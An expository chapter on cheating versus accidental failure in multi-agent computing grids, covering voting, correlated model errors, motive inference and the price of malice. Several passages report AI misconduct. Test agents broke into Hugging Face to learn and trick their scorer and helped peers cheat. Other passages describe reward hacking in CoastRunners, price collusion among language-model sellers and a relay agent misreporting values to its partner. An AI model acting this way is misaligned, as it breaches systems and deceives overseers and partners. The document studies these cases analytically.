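A sanction works by changing what an agent chooses to do. If a worker errs in 5% of jobs regardless of what it intends, raising the fine from 8 to 800 does not change that rate. The owner may buy better memory to avoid the fine, but the fine does not help an owner who does not know that the worker is misreading the protocol.

Redundancy does not depend on anyone's motives. Suppose three workers compute the same yes-or-no job, the grid accepts the majority answer, and each worker errs independently with probability 0.05. The majority is wrong if exactly two workers err or if all three do:

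3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725.

The error rate falls from one job in 20 to about one in 138 (0.00725). The second figure is an upper limit if the answer is a number, because two workers that err independently will often return different wrong numbers. The grid then has no majority, but it can detect that an error has occurred.

Missing replies are easier to tolerate, because one reply is enough if all the replies that arrive are correct. If each of three workers independently fails to reply with probability 0.05, the probability that none replies is 0.05³ = 0.000125. Agents that give different answers to different members are harder to tolerate, because the members may disagree about the result of the vote. Protocols that allow for such agents need more members.

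Voting on every ordinary job would turn the grid's surplus of 3 into a loss, because three computations cost 6 and the result is worth only 5 to the submitter. The two extra computations cost 4, which is worthwhile only if a wrong result costs the submitter more than about 94. Voting can also hide failing components. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system which outvotes such components without reporting them may lose them one by one until it has no redundancy left, so the grid should record every disagreement, even when the majority is right.

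### Common causes

The calculation assumes that the workers err independently. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults, which have different causes, from related faults, which share a cause. Identical workers protect adequately against chips that wear out at different times, but not against a bug that always produces the same wrong digit, because every copy contains the bug. The usual remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams build the same function in different ways.

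In a common-cause failure, several agents fail at once for the same reason. Suppose each worker still errs in 5% of jobs, but some of those errors have a shared cause that makes all the workers give the same wrong answer, while the rest remain independent.

| Share of a worker's errors with a common cause | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 0.6% |
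| Half | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If half the errors have a common cause, that cause alone makes the majority wrong in 2.5% of jobs, however many workers vote. If only two of three workers share the fault, they outvote the third, which then looks like the deviant even though it followed the protocol correctly.

Agents with different owners can still share a design. Every owner in the grid may have chosen the same numerical library because it was the best available. Jensen and Lesser describe a related pattern, lock-in, in which each agent does better by conforming to the others, but the system loses the diversity that helps it survive sudden changes and attacks. In an open system, a submitter often cannot see what its workers have in common.

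### How often different models make the same error

Different language models often make the same errors, so choosing workers that run on different models protects a submitter less than it would if the errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

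Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers tempt almost any solver. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this by estimating from other models how attractive each question's wrong answers were. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, models still shared more errors on average than chance would predict. Shared errors undermine a vote equally whether they come from tempting wrong answers or from a shared design.

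Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated errors affect majority voting. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. The judges averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 98% accurate, but it was only 93.3% accurate. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they erred on exactly the same pairs. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was 68% accurate, below the judges' average of 71%.

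Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models this comes to about 1.4. For a panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, *ρ* was 0.21 and the effective number was 3.5. The formula shows how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

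Shared errors can also come from shared habits. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that the answer key marked as wrong. In one, all four gave a chemical energy per mole, while the key gave it per gram. Two of the six answers were correct but in a different format, so a faulty grader can make models look more alike than they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found the same grading problem on a larger scale. It tested models from six companies and looked at the questions that at least one model got wrong. The share of these questions that a majority of the models got wrong fell from 47% under the first grading to 14% after a provisional review. Even so, the models still tended to get the same questions right or wrong.

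The choice of questions also affects how often systems make the same errors. In *ClinEdge*, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, but those cases were unusually hard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation arises because unexpected events surprise all forecasters.

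Shared errors also affect people who deal with several systems in turn. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas almost every applicant would get at least one if the rankings were random and independent.

Choosing models from different families does not reliably reduce shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy on the 400 pairs from 90% to 91.5%. This was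 still below the 93.3% of the best three alone, because the smaller models erred much more often. A submitter choosing workers for a vote therefore needs to know how often each one errs and how often they err together. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring both on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which in the grid would mean sending candidate workers some jobs whose results the submitter already knows.

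## Telling a cheat from an agent that failed

A submitter can measure how often a worker on the grid errs by sending it jobs with known answers. But the submitter sees only the results, which don't show whether an error came from cheating or a fault. Anyone who wants to fine cheats and repair faulty workers has to tell them apart.

### Evidence from wrong results

Suppose that one worker in ten is a cheat that returns wrong results half the time, while the other nine are honest and err in 5% of jobs. A submitter tries a worker at random and gets a wrong result. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this worker is a cheat is

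(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53.

If the worker's second result is also wrong, the probability that it is a cheat rises to 0.025 / 0.02725, or about 0.92. Each wrong result multiplies the odds of cheating by ten, because a cheat is ten times as likely as an honest worker to produce one, and each correct result roughly halves them. Four correct results after a single wrong one bring the probability down to 0.08, slightly below its starting value.

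These figures depend on the share of cheats in the grid. If only one worker in a hundred cheats, one wrong result raises the probability that a worker is a cheat to 0.09, and two raise it to 0.50. Nobody has counted the cheats in an open system, so two submitters with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether a worker is a cheat.

The calculation also assumes that no honest worker errs in more than 5% of jobs. A group of a hundred workers might instead include 10 cheats, 85 sound workers and 5 honest ones with defective chips that spoil half their jobs. A worker from this group that returns two wrong results in two jobs is a cheat with probability 0.63, has a defective chip with probability 0.32 and is sound with probability 0.05. More wrong results would nearly rule out a sound worker, but a cheat would remain twice as likely as an honest one with a defective chip, however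 many results came in, because both spoil jobs at the same rate.

If a cheat has flawless hardware and fabricates only 5% of its results, it errs exactly as often as the sound workers, so you can't tell it from them by error rate. Cheating this rarely saves it only 0.1 per job on average, while a cheat that fabricates half its results saves 1.

The pattern of errors may still suggest cheating. Suppose a worker got five of a hundred jobs wrong, and all five were among the ten that took the most computing, where fabricating a result saves the most work. If errors were random, all five would fall among those ten about once in 300,000 times. But an overheating processor also fails mostly on long jobs, so the pattern doesn't establish that the worker cheated.

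### Why more observation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine what the agent wants. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown. A policy, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function, R, specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skill, errors and biases. The observer knows π and looks for a planner and a reward function that satisfy p(R) = π.

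A worker that returns wrong results on long jobs may be planning well to save money, or planning badly while trying to return correct results. Both explanations fit everything it does, and watching it in more environments may not show which is right. For any reward function, some planner (a way of turning a reward function into a policy) produces the observed policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward.

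Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function, and they find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the agent has no goals and would act the same way whatever its reward function, and in another, its reward function rewards exactly the actions it takes. Any sensible explanation also has a rival of similar complexity in which the agent has the opposite goals and reliably picks the worst way to achieve them. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

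Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. In the grid, it is reasonable to assume that owners would rather keep the 2 that a computation costs. That assumption is less safe for a stranger whose business is unknown.

### Changing what pays

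An observer who has some idea of what an agent gains by deviating can ask whether the agent would still deviate without that gain, if its abilities and information stayed the same. If it would not, the agent was deviating for gain.

A submitter could run the test by offering a worker the bargain described earlier, 3 for each correct result, on a batch of jobs whose answers the submitter already knows. The worker then profits only if it computes, earning a net 1 per job, so a cheat that wants money will compute. A worker with a defective chip will still get half the jobs wrong, so the test separates two workers that previously had the same error rate.

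For this to work, the submitter has to know what the worker gains by deviating, and the worker has to notice the offer and believe it. The test jobs must be as long and hard as the ones that went wrong. The test must also be quick, because if the owner spends the extra income on better memory, a faulty worker will improve just as a cheat would.

The number of jobs needed depends on how often the worker errs. If it normally gets half its jobs wrong, five correct results in a row are fairly convincing, since a defective chip would produce such a run only 3% of the time. If it normally gets 5% wrong, the submitter needs 59 correct results in a row to bring that chance below 5%. At 3 per result, exposing a cheat that saves 0.1 per job would then cost 177.

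An agent that keeps deviating after the offer may still be malicious, because a worker willing to accept a loss to do harm would keep returning wrong results, just as a broken one would.

### Competence and willingness

Research on trust draws a similar line between what a partner can do and what it is willing to do. *The impact of competence and benevolence in a computational model of Trust* (Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues, 2018) describes Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's model, in which trust rests on separate beliefs about a partner's competence, disposition and potential to do harm, and about outside opportunities and dangers. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) formalizes the distinction in a logic with one operator for competence trust, the belief that another agent can produce the expected result, and another for disposition trust,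 the belief that it is willing to do what one needs. A submitter can therefore be nearly certain that a worker is able to compute a job and still doubt that it will.

Deljoo and colleagues observe that most computational models estimate trustworthiness "as a block" rather than assessing competence and disposition separately. They add that information about each may be hard to get where agents come and go. Some models leave out willingness. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes that agents are willing and honest, but acknowledges that unwillingness and dishonesty are common in more realistic settings.

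The model of Deljoo and colleagues gives each partner a benevolence score, which averages the outcomes of its dealings with the evaluating agent, and a competence score, which averages the outcomes that other agents report. In a simulation, benevolence rose from 0.22 after 20 rounds to 0.86 after 100, and the competence scores of three agents rose from 0.18–0.28 to 0.54–0.88. But both scores use the same kind of evidence: whether the partner did its duty on time, late or not at all. A willing worker with a defective chip would therefore score badly on benevolence too. The model then averages the two scores into one. The simulation assumed that all agents were honest, so it did not test whether the scores can identify a cheat.

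A more direct attempt is *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (Smith and desJardins, 2005). Competence, *c*, is the probability that an agent carries out the action it intended. Integrity is the agent's commitment to its reputation, represented by *γ*, its belief about how likely another round is. In the paper's model, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A random multiplier, *M*, which averages 1 but is occasionally much larger, scales the payoffs in each round.

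An agent with *γ* = 0.8 expects four more rounds on average. If one defection ends cooperation for good, as the framework assumes, an agent that defects gains 2*M* now and loses about 2 in each later round. It therefore gains overall when *M* exceeds about 4, which happens in roughly 2% of rounds. Such an agent cheats only in large deals, and it lets its partners down less often than an honest worker that errs in 5% of jobs.

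Smith and desJardins set strategies that used estimates of *c* and *γ* against three simpler ones: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Successful strategies multiplied over 1,000 generations. When no agent made mistakes and *γ* was 0.8, the two strategies that took account of their own *γ* eliminated all the others. When competence was 0.8, tit-for-tat won easily and those two survived only in small numbers. Smith and desJardins attribute this to the assumption that a player who suffers one defection will defect from then on, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates again once its partner does.

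The framework thus did best where there were no accidents to tell apart from cheating. The experimenters also gave the strategies correct estimates of both quantities, an advantage that no real submitter has. Learning the estimates from experience remained a goal, which *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents* (Smith and desJardins, 2009) later took up for open multi-agent systems.

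### Hard cases

An intruder might take over an honest owner's worker, sell its computing time elsewhere and return invented numbers to the grid. Paying the owner more for correct results would not change this, so the deviation is unintended on the owner's part. It is cheating on the intruder's part, because paying the intruder more might stop it. Applying the counterfactual test therefore requires specifying whose gain is at stake. Here the grid can fine the owner but not the intruder, who chose to deviate. Restoring the machine and replacing its keys removes the cause, while a fine at most gives the owner a reason to secure the machine better.

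An agent may also want something the observer does not know about. For example, if a rival of the submitter pays a worker 10 to return wrong results, the worker can look broken to a submitter who offers it 3 for correct ones. The test is therefore more informative when the worker improves after the pay changes, because it was probably able to do the job all along. A worker that does not improve may be broken, or the submitter may have offered something it does not value enough.

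If the grid fines cheats but excuses breakdowns, a cheat might pretend to be broken. By fabricating half its results, it saves an average of 1 per job, or 1,000 over its next thousand jobs. It would make a profit of only 5 by passing a test of five jobs that pay 3 each, so it does better to fail on purpose and still be excused as broken. The submitter could disguise the test as ordinary well-paid work. The grid could also stop sending jobs to workers that seem broken, which would remove the benefit of pretending but hurt the owners of machines that really had broken down. Repeating a job may expose a careless cheat, since many software bugs give the same wrong result every time and invented numbers vary, but a careful one would remember its invented result and give it again.

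Some deviations are neither cheating nor unintended, because some agents knowingly break a rule for the good of the system. Suppose a computing grid requires workers to take jobs in order of arrival, and a worker runs a flood forecast before a cartoon-rendering job that arrived earlier. The worker gains nothing, so it has not cheated. It understood the rule and could have followed it, so the deviation was intended. Malicious deviations can also fall outside both categories.

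To count as cheating, an act has to bring a gain that the agent or its owner receives. An outcome the agent merely prefers is not enough, because every deliberate act would then be for gain, and the definition would exclude nothing an agent does on purpose. A worker that moves forecasts forward only because it cares about floods therefore does not gain in this sense. Since any cheat can claim a noble motive, it helps to know whether the worker still moves forecasts forward when doing so costs it money. If it does, a fine would discourage a useful act, and it would be better to write an exception into the grid's rule.

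The last difficulty is a learned policy that exploits a flaw without intending to. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It did not finish the course because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Similarly, if an owner trained a grid worker to get results accepted and the grid checked only the first four digits, the worker might learn to stop after four digits without representing the rule, the check or the money saved.

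The counterfactual test gives two results for this worker. If the grid starts checking every digit, the worker still stops at four digits, as a faulty one would. If the owner then retrains it under the new checks, the habit disappears, as cheating would. Training produced the habit because of the gain, but the worker did not choose it for gain, so the deviation is unintended. An owner who discovers the habit and keeps it because it saves money is cheating. A fine can change the worker's behaviour only through its owner or its training.

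### Disputed motives in a real attack

Investigators seldom see an agent's reasoning, but they did in a case described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI ran all the agents, so this was not an open system, and members of an open system could expect to have much weaker evidence about one another.

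The instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many tasks were impossible that way. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, although the two motives were often hard to separate.

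These counts are rough because a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested a simpler reading, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task.

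On all these readings, the attack was deliberate. The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and few held back because of it, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation. Self-interest does not explain everything either. The analysis tagged 21 of the 100 agents as wanting to help their peers, and some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information only others could use. Like the worker with the flood forecast, those agents knowingly broke the rules against their own interest, but they did it to help other agents that were trying to cheat.

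The agents also wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by forbidden means. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and a cheat the agents had already found would have earned full marks. A counterfactual test therefore has to change what the agent believes about the reward, since changing the reward alone may have no effect.

Nobody ran such a test on the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it, so the investigators could not put it in new situations, and their work did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators would ask whether agents would do worse things under other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. In an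 open system, an owner has little reason to give strangers the access such an inquiry would need.

### Whether the cause matters

After a wrong result, a submitter doesn't need to know whether the worker cheated or broke down to decide whether to switch to another worker. The submitter loses 5 in either case. If one worker in ten is a cheat, a worker that has just returned a wrong result has a 29% chance of getting the next job wrong, compared with 9.5% for a worker chosen at random, so the submitter should switch.

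Steghöfer and Reif (2012), in *Die Guten, die Bösen und die Vertrauenswürdigen*, describe an electricity system that they assume outside agents may obstruct, intentionally or unintentionally. The system compares the output that power plants forecast with what they deliver, and uses the resulting credibility values to schedule production. If a plant delivers 10% less than it forecast, the system has to find the missing power elsewhere, whether the operator exaggerated or the wind dropped. The credibility values don't distinguish between these causes, and neither do many reputation scores. Even a protocol that can prove a member sent contradictory messages does not establish why it sent them.

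But the cause of a deviation determines which remedy works, as with fines and redundancy. A clearer protocol helps a worker that misread the old one but not a worker that ignored it. Steghöfer and Reif themselves use a different tool where agents can choose to break norms: sanctions that keep violators from gaining an unfair advantage.

The cause of a worker's errors also affects how well its past error rate predicts its future one when the checks change. Suppose two workers each get 5% of jobs wrong, one because of a defective chip and the other because it fabricates results as often as it judges safe. If the grid halves its checks, the worker with the defective chip will still get 5% of jobs wrong, but the cheat may fabricate far more.

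A submitter with plenty of other workers to choose from can usually ignore whether a worker cheated or failed, and just use another one. The grid's designer has to consider the difference, because they must divide a budget between checking for cheats and buying spare machines before knowing who will join.

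## How each kind of deviation lowers efficiency

When every member of the grid complies, each job gives its submitter 5 and uses 2 of its worker's resources, for a surplus of 3. Suppose a fifth of the members submit jobs but never compute any. Four jobs in five still yield 3 and the rest yield nothing, so the average surplus falls to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Suppose instead that every member computes its job but a fifth of the results are wrong. Workers still spend 2 on every job, so the average surplus falls to 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2. A spoiled job lowers the total surplus by 5, compared with 3 for a skipped job, because the worker has still spent 2 on it.

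### Who bears the loss

Honest members are no better off among cheats than among faulty workers. In both cases a fifth of their jobs go wrong, so they receive 4 a round, spend 2 and keep 2. A cheat receives the same 4 and spends nothing. The grid with cheats has the higher average only because that average includes the cheats' savings.

| Share of jobs spoiled | Honest member's payoff, whatever the cause | Cheat's payoff | Average payoff if cheats spoil the jobs |
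|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

With 60% cheats, the grid still has a surplus of 1.2 per member, but the cheats take all of it. Above 60%, honest members lose by taking part and would do better to leave, and the cheats would then have nobody to exploit.

The cause of a deviation doesn't always determine how much work it wastes. A worker whose power fails before it starts a job has done no work, so the system loses 3, the same as when a worker cheats. A wrong result can also do more damage than a missing one. If a submitter loses a further 4 by acting on a wrong result, and a fifth of members fabricate results, the average falls to 1.6, compared with 2.4 if those members had returned nothing.

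### How cheating spreads

In the table, a cheat earns 2 more than an honest member at every level of cheating, so members that copy whoever earns more will keep switching to cheating. Suppose that each round every honest member compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member, and half of those whose comparison is with a cheat become cheats. Starting from 20%, the share of cheats reaches 74% after five rounds and almost 99% after ten. The average surplus falls from 2.4 to 0.8 and then to about 0.04. The switching stops only if something removes the cheats' advantage, such as an expected fine of more than 2.

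This simple rule ignores members that leave and members that never cheat. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats that they saw accepted, which suggests that the tendency is real, although some models resisted it.

A defective chip doesn't give its owner the advantage that cheating does, so nobody has a reason to copy it. If a fifth of results fail this month and the hardware stays the same, about a fifth will fail next month. Accidental failures can still spread in other ways. When one worker crashes, its jobs may overload the others, and machines with the same faulty update will fail together.

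### What checking costs

Defences also reduce the surplus. Computing every ordinary job three times costs more than the results are worth. Rechecking a random quarter of jobs costs an average of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 per job, which leaves a surplus of 2.5 per job when everyone complies.

That 0.5 brings different benefits against cheating and against accidents. If the rechecks and fines deter all cheating, they protect the unchecked jobs too, and their benefit exceeds the 0.5 once more than one member in six would otherwise have cheated. If cheating spreads by imitation, they may be worthwhile even when there are only a few cheats, because the surplus would otherwise fall close to zero.

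A recheck can correct an accidental error but not prevent it. If a fifth of results are wrong and every recheck is correct, rechecking a quarter of jobs recovers 0.25 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.25 per job, half of what it costs, so the surplus falls from 2 to 1.75. Random rechecks of faulty workers directly raise the surplus only when more than 40% of results are wrong, or when a wrong result does more harm than a missing one. They may also help indirectly by showing submitters which workers to avoid.

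### The price of anarchy and the price of malice

The price of anarchy is game theorists' standard measure of how much efficiency a system loses when its agents act in their own interest. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2023) defines it as the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the agents could achieve together. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. For games that count benefits instead of costs, the ratio is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's game, the agents end up with 4 between them when they could have had 8, so the price of anarchy is 2. In the shared-pot game it is 128 / 80 = 1.6. In a grid without enforcement, nobody computes, so the surplus is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

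The price of anarchy covers all self-interested choices, including lawful ones, and assumes that agents have settled into an equilibrium. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (2019) extends it to agents whose behaviour evolves over time, which is closer to the imitation described above.

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, asked what happens when some members of a selfish system want to do damage. Their price of malice compares a system that contains *b* malicious agents with one that contains none. Let PoB(*b*) be the cost of the worst equilibrium with *b* malicious agents, divided by the lowest attainable cost. Then

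PoM(*b*) = PoB(*b*) / PoB(0).

A price of malice of 3 means that malicious agents triple the inefficiency that selfishness alone causes. The measure includes only the selfish agents' costs, because otherwise a malicious agent could make the system look worse by hurting itself.

Moscibroda and colleagues point out that a designer can reduce a high price of anarchy with taxes or payments, but malicious agents don't respond to incentives. Often the only remedy is to keep them out, or at least to limit their number.

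### A game about viruses

Moscibroda and colleagues calculate both prices for computers that can protect themselves against a virus. The computers form a rectangular grid, each linked to its immediate neighbours. Each either pays 1 for antivirus software or goes unprotected and loses *L* if infected. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads through every unprotected computer it can reach. In a network of *n* computers, an unprotected computer in a connected group of *k* unprotected ones therefore has an expected loss of *L* × *k*/*n*. Protection is worth buying when *k* is larger than *n*/*L*.

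In a network of 100 rows and 100 columns with *L* = 100, protection is worth buying in any group larger than 100. One equilibrium has every second column protected. Each unprotected computer is then in a group of 100 and has an expected loss of 1, which equals the price of the software. If a protected computer dropped its software, it would usually connect two columns into a group of 201, and its expected loss would be 2.01. Nobody gains by switching, and the total cost is 10,000.

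A planner could do better by protecting every fifth row and every fifth column, which leaves unprotected blocks of 16 computers. The software then costs 3,600, and the other 6,400 computers have an expected loss of 0.16 each, for a total of 4,624. Selfish owners would not keep this arrangement, because the owner of a computer on the boundary between two blocks pays 1 for software but would expect to lose only 0.33 without it. Most of the benefit of protecting that computer goes to other owners. The price of anarchy in this network is therefore at least 2.2. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that it grows with the cube root of *n*/*L*.

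The malicious computers in the game claim to be protected when they are not. The others don't suspect this, so they keep to their equilibrium. One liar in a protected column joins the two unprotected columns beside it and raises the total cost from 10,000 to about 10,200. Ten liars in neighbouring protected columns join eleven unprotected ones into a single group, and the cost rises to 21,100. With 49 liars, less than half a percent of the computers, every unprotected computer belongs to one group and the cost exceeds 257,000, about 26 times the original. Damage grows roughly with the square of the number of liars, because each new one enlarges the group and also raises the risk for everyone already in it.

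Antivirus software that fails without warning opens the same kind of gap as a lie, but accidental failures aren't targeted. If ten failures are in protected columns far apart, each connects only two unprotected columns, and the total cost rises to about 12,000 instead of 21,100. When the failures share a cause, such as a bad update, they may affect many columns at once and do as much damage as a planned attack.

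Malicious agents can also prevent a system from reaching a stable state. Moscibroda and colleagues show that on a simple chain of computers, a single malicious computer that repeatedly drops and restores its protection can make others endlessly buy and abandon protective software. On any network, two such computers are enough to cause this, provided the others don't know about the attack.

### When harmful agents improve the outcome

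The result changes if computers know how many liars there are but not where they are. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that each selfish computer minimises the worst loss it could suffer, as though the liars had arranged themselves to harm it. In the example, if there are at least 100 liars, every other computer protects itself. The total cost is then 9,900, whereas it would exceed 250,000 if nobody suspected the liars. Each selfish computer has a cost of 1, the same as the average in the original equilibrium without liars.

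With fewer liars, caution might even leave the selfish members better off than they would be with no liars, because they otherwise buy too little protection and fear pushes them to buy more. Moscibroda and colleagues call the possible gain the fear factor, the inverse of the price of malice, and prove that it is at most 48/√π, or about 27. This bound does not establish that any gain occurs, and they say only that the price of malice can "potentially" be less than 1. They also expect the effect to weaken if members learn roughly where the liars are.

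Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, give a clearer case that doesn't involve such extreme caution. They measure the change directly by comparing the same game with and without malicious players. In their simplest example, three players each choose to collaborate, defect or inspect. Inspecting lowers the inspector's own payoff but also hurts anyone who defects.

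With the following payoffs, a malicious player can leave self-interested players better off. Everyone starts with 10. A defector gains 1 and lowers every other player's payoff by 3. An inspector loses 2 and lowers each collaborator's payoff by 4 and each defector's by 6. Three self-interested players all defect and end with 10 + 1 − 6 = 5 each. If one of them turns malicious, it inspects, since inspecting always does the most harm. Defecting would now gain each of the other two 1 but increase its loss from the inspection by 2, so they both collaborate and end with 10 − 4 = 6 each instead of 5.

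Malicious agents can sometimes improve the outcome for the other agents. Babaioff and colleagues call this the windfall of malice, and show that it can arise in traffic networks where drivers choose their own routes. It requires that self-interest has already made the outcome worse than necessary, and that the attack reduces the payoff of selfish choices more than that of cooperative ones. The other agents must also anticipate the attack and be able to change what they do. In other networks, malicious traffic makes everyone slower, and sometimes it leaves no stable set of routes.

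These conditions do not hold in the grid. A malicious worker that returns wrong results hurts all submitters equally, including those that compute honestly for others, so nobody gains a new reason to compute. *Fear in Mediation* reports that, in a large class of games, a mediator who recommends moves to the agents cannot produce the windfall in the absence of malice. This class includes the traffic games of Babaioff and colleagues, where no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium. Mediation does work in some other games, including one in which malice itself brings no benefit.

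### Free riding on Gnutella

Gnutella was a file-sharing network with no central server, which anyone could join by running a compatible program. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) recorded its traffic for 24 hours in August 2000. Of the 33,335 computers in the sample, 66% shared no files. The top 1% of computers shared 37% of all files, and the top 20% shared 98%.

Sharing files did not always help either. In a second sample of 11,585 computers that offered files, 63% never answered a search, probably because nobody wanted what they had. The top 1% provided 47% of the answers, and the number of files a computer offered was almost unrelated to the number of searches it answered.

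Some Gnutella users who contributed nothing may have meant to share files. Two computers could not send each other files if both were behind equipment that let several machines share one internet address. Adar and Huberman called this unintentional but included it in their estimate, which raised the share of non-contributors to 69%. The software did not require anyone to share, so even deliberate free riding was not cheating in the sense used here.

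A person who copies a file doesn't use it up, so a free rider on Gnutella harms the others less directly than a grid member that never computes. The harm comes from congestion, because each computer can send only a few files at a time and the few that hold popular files become overloaded. Searches also travel only a limited number of steps through the network, so useful files move out of reach as more members with nothing to offer join. But Adar and Huberman counted contributions and did not measure how much slower or less successful downloads became. In *Sharing and hoarding*, Stalder (2000) considered the data important but the conclusions questionable, and described the study as an analysis of traffic at a single node. However, the researchers had reconnected at different points in the network for at least the searches.

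Adar and Huberman warned that free riding might eventually make such systems collapse. Five years later Gnutella was still running, but *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that its overall performance was getting worse.

Requiring contributions can also cause waste. Adar and Huberman recall that dial-up bulletin boards required users to upload something before they could download, so users uploaded bad artwork and randomly generated text. On Napster, a file-sharing service that shared downloaded files by default, some users claimed to have slow connections so that others would not download from them.

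### Free riding and bargaining among language models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, become free riders in public-goods games like the shared pot described earlier. If better reasoning mainly helps an agent see that it gains more by keeping its tokens, a system of more capable agents may be less efficient.

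*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of small experiments in which language-model agents could gain at one another's expense. The experiments help distinguish behaviour that destroys value from behaviour that only moves it from one agent to another.

In one experiment, three sellers with costs of 10 set prices over ten rounds, and the seller with the lowest price made the sale each round. The experimenters counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when it also gave the sellers a patient character. A sale took place every round whatever the price, so high prices moved money from the buyer to the sellers without changing total surplus.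 In a real market, high prices lower efficiency when they drive away buyers who would have paid more than the goods cost to produce.

In another experiment, a relay agent knew the value of several locations and had to pass the values on to a partner, which chose a location first. The relay's instructions put the team's score first and its own second. It misreported values in all eight runs, at an average rate of 56.2%. In the run published as an example, the relay hid the best location each round so that its partner would take the second best. (Judging by the accompanying discussion, the table's columns for true and reported values appear to be swapped.) The relay ended with 8 points and its partner with 4, and honest reports would have reversed those scores. The cheating therefore halved the partner's score but left the team's total at 12, the most it could have earned. However, a partner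 that stopped believing the relay might well choose worse locations.

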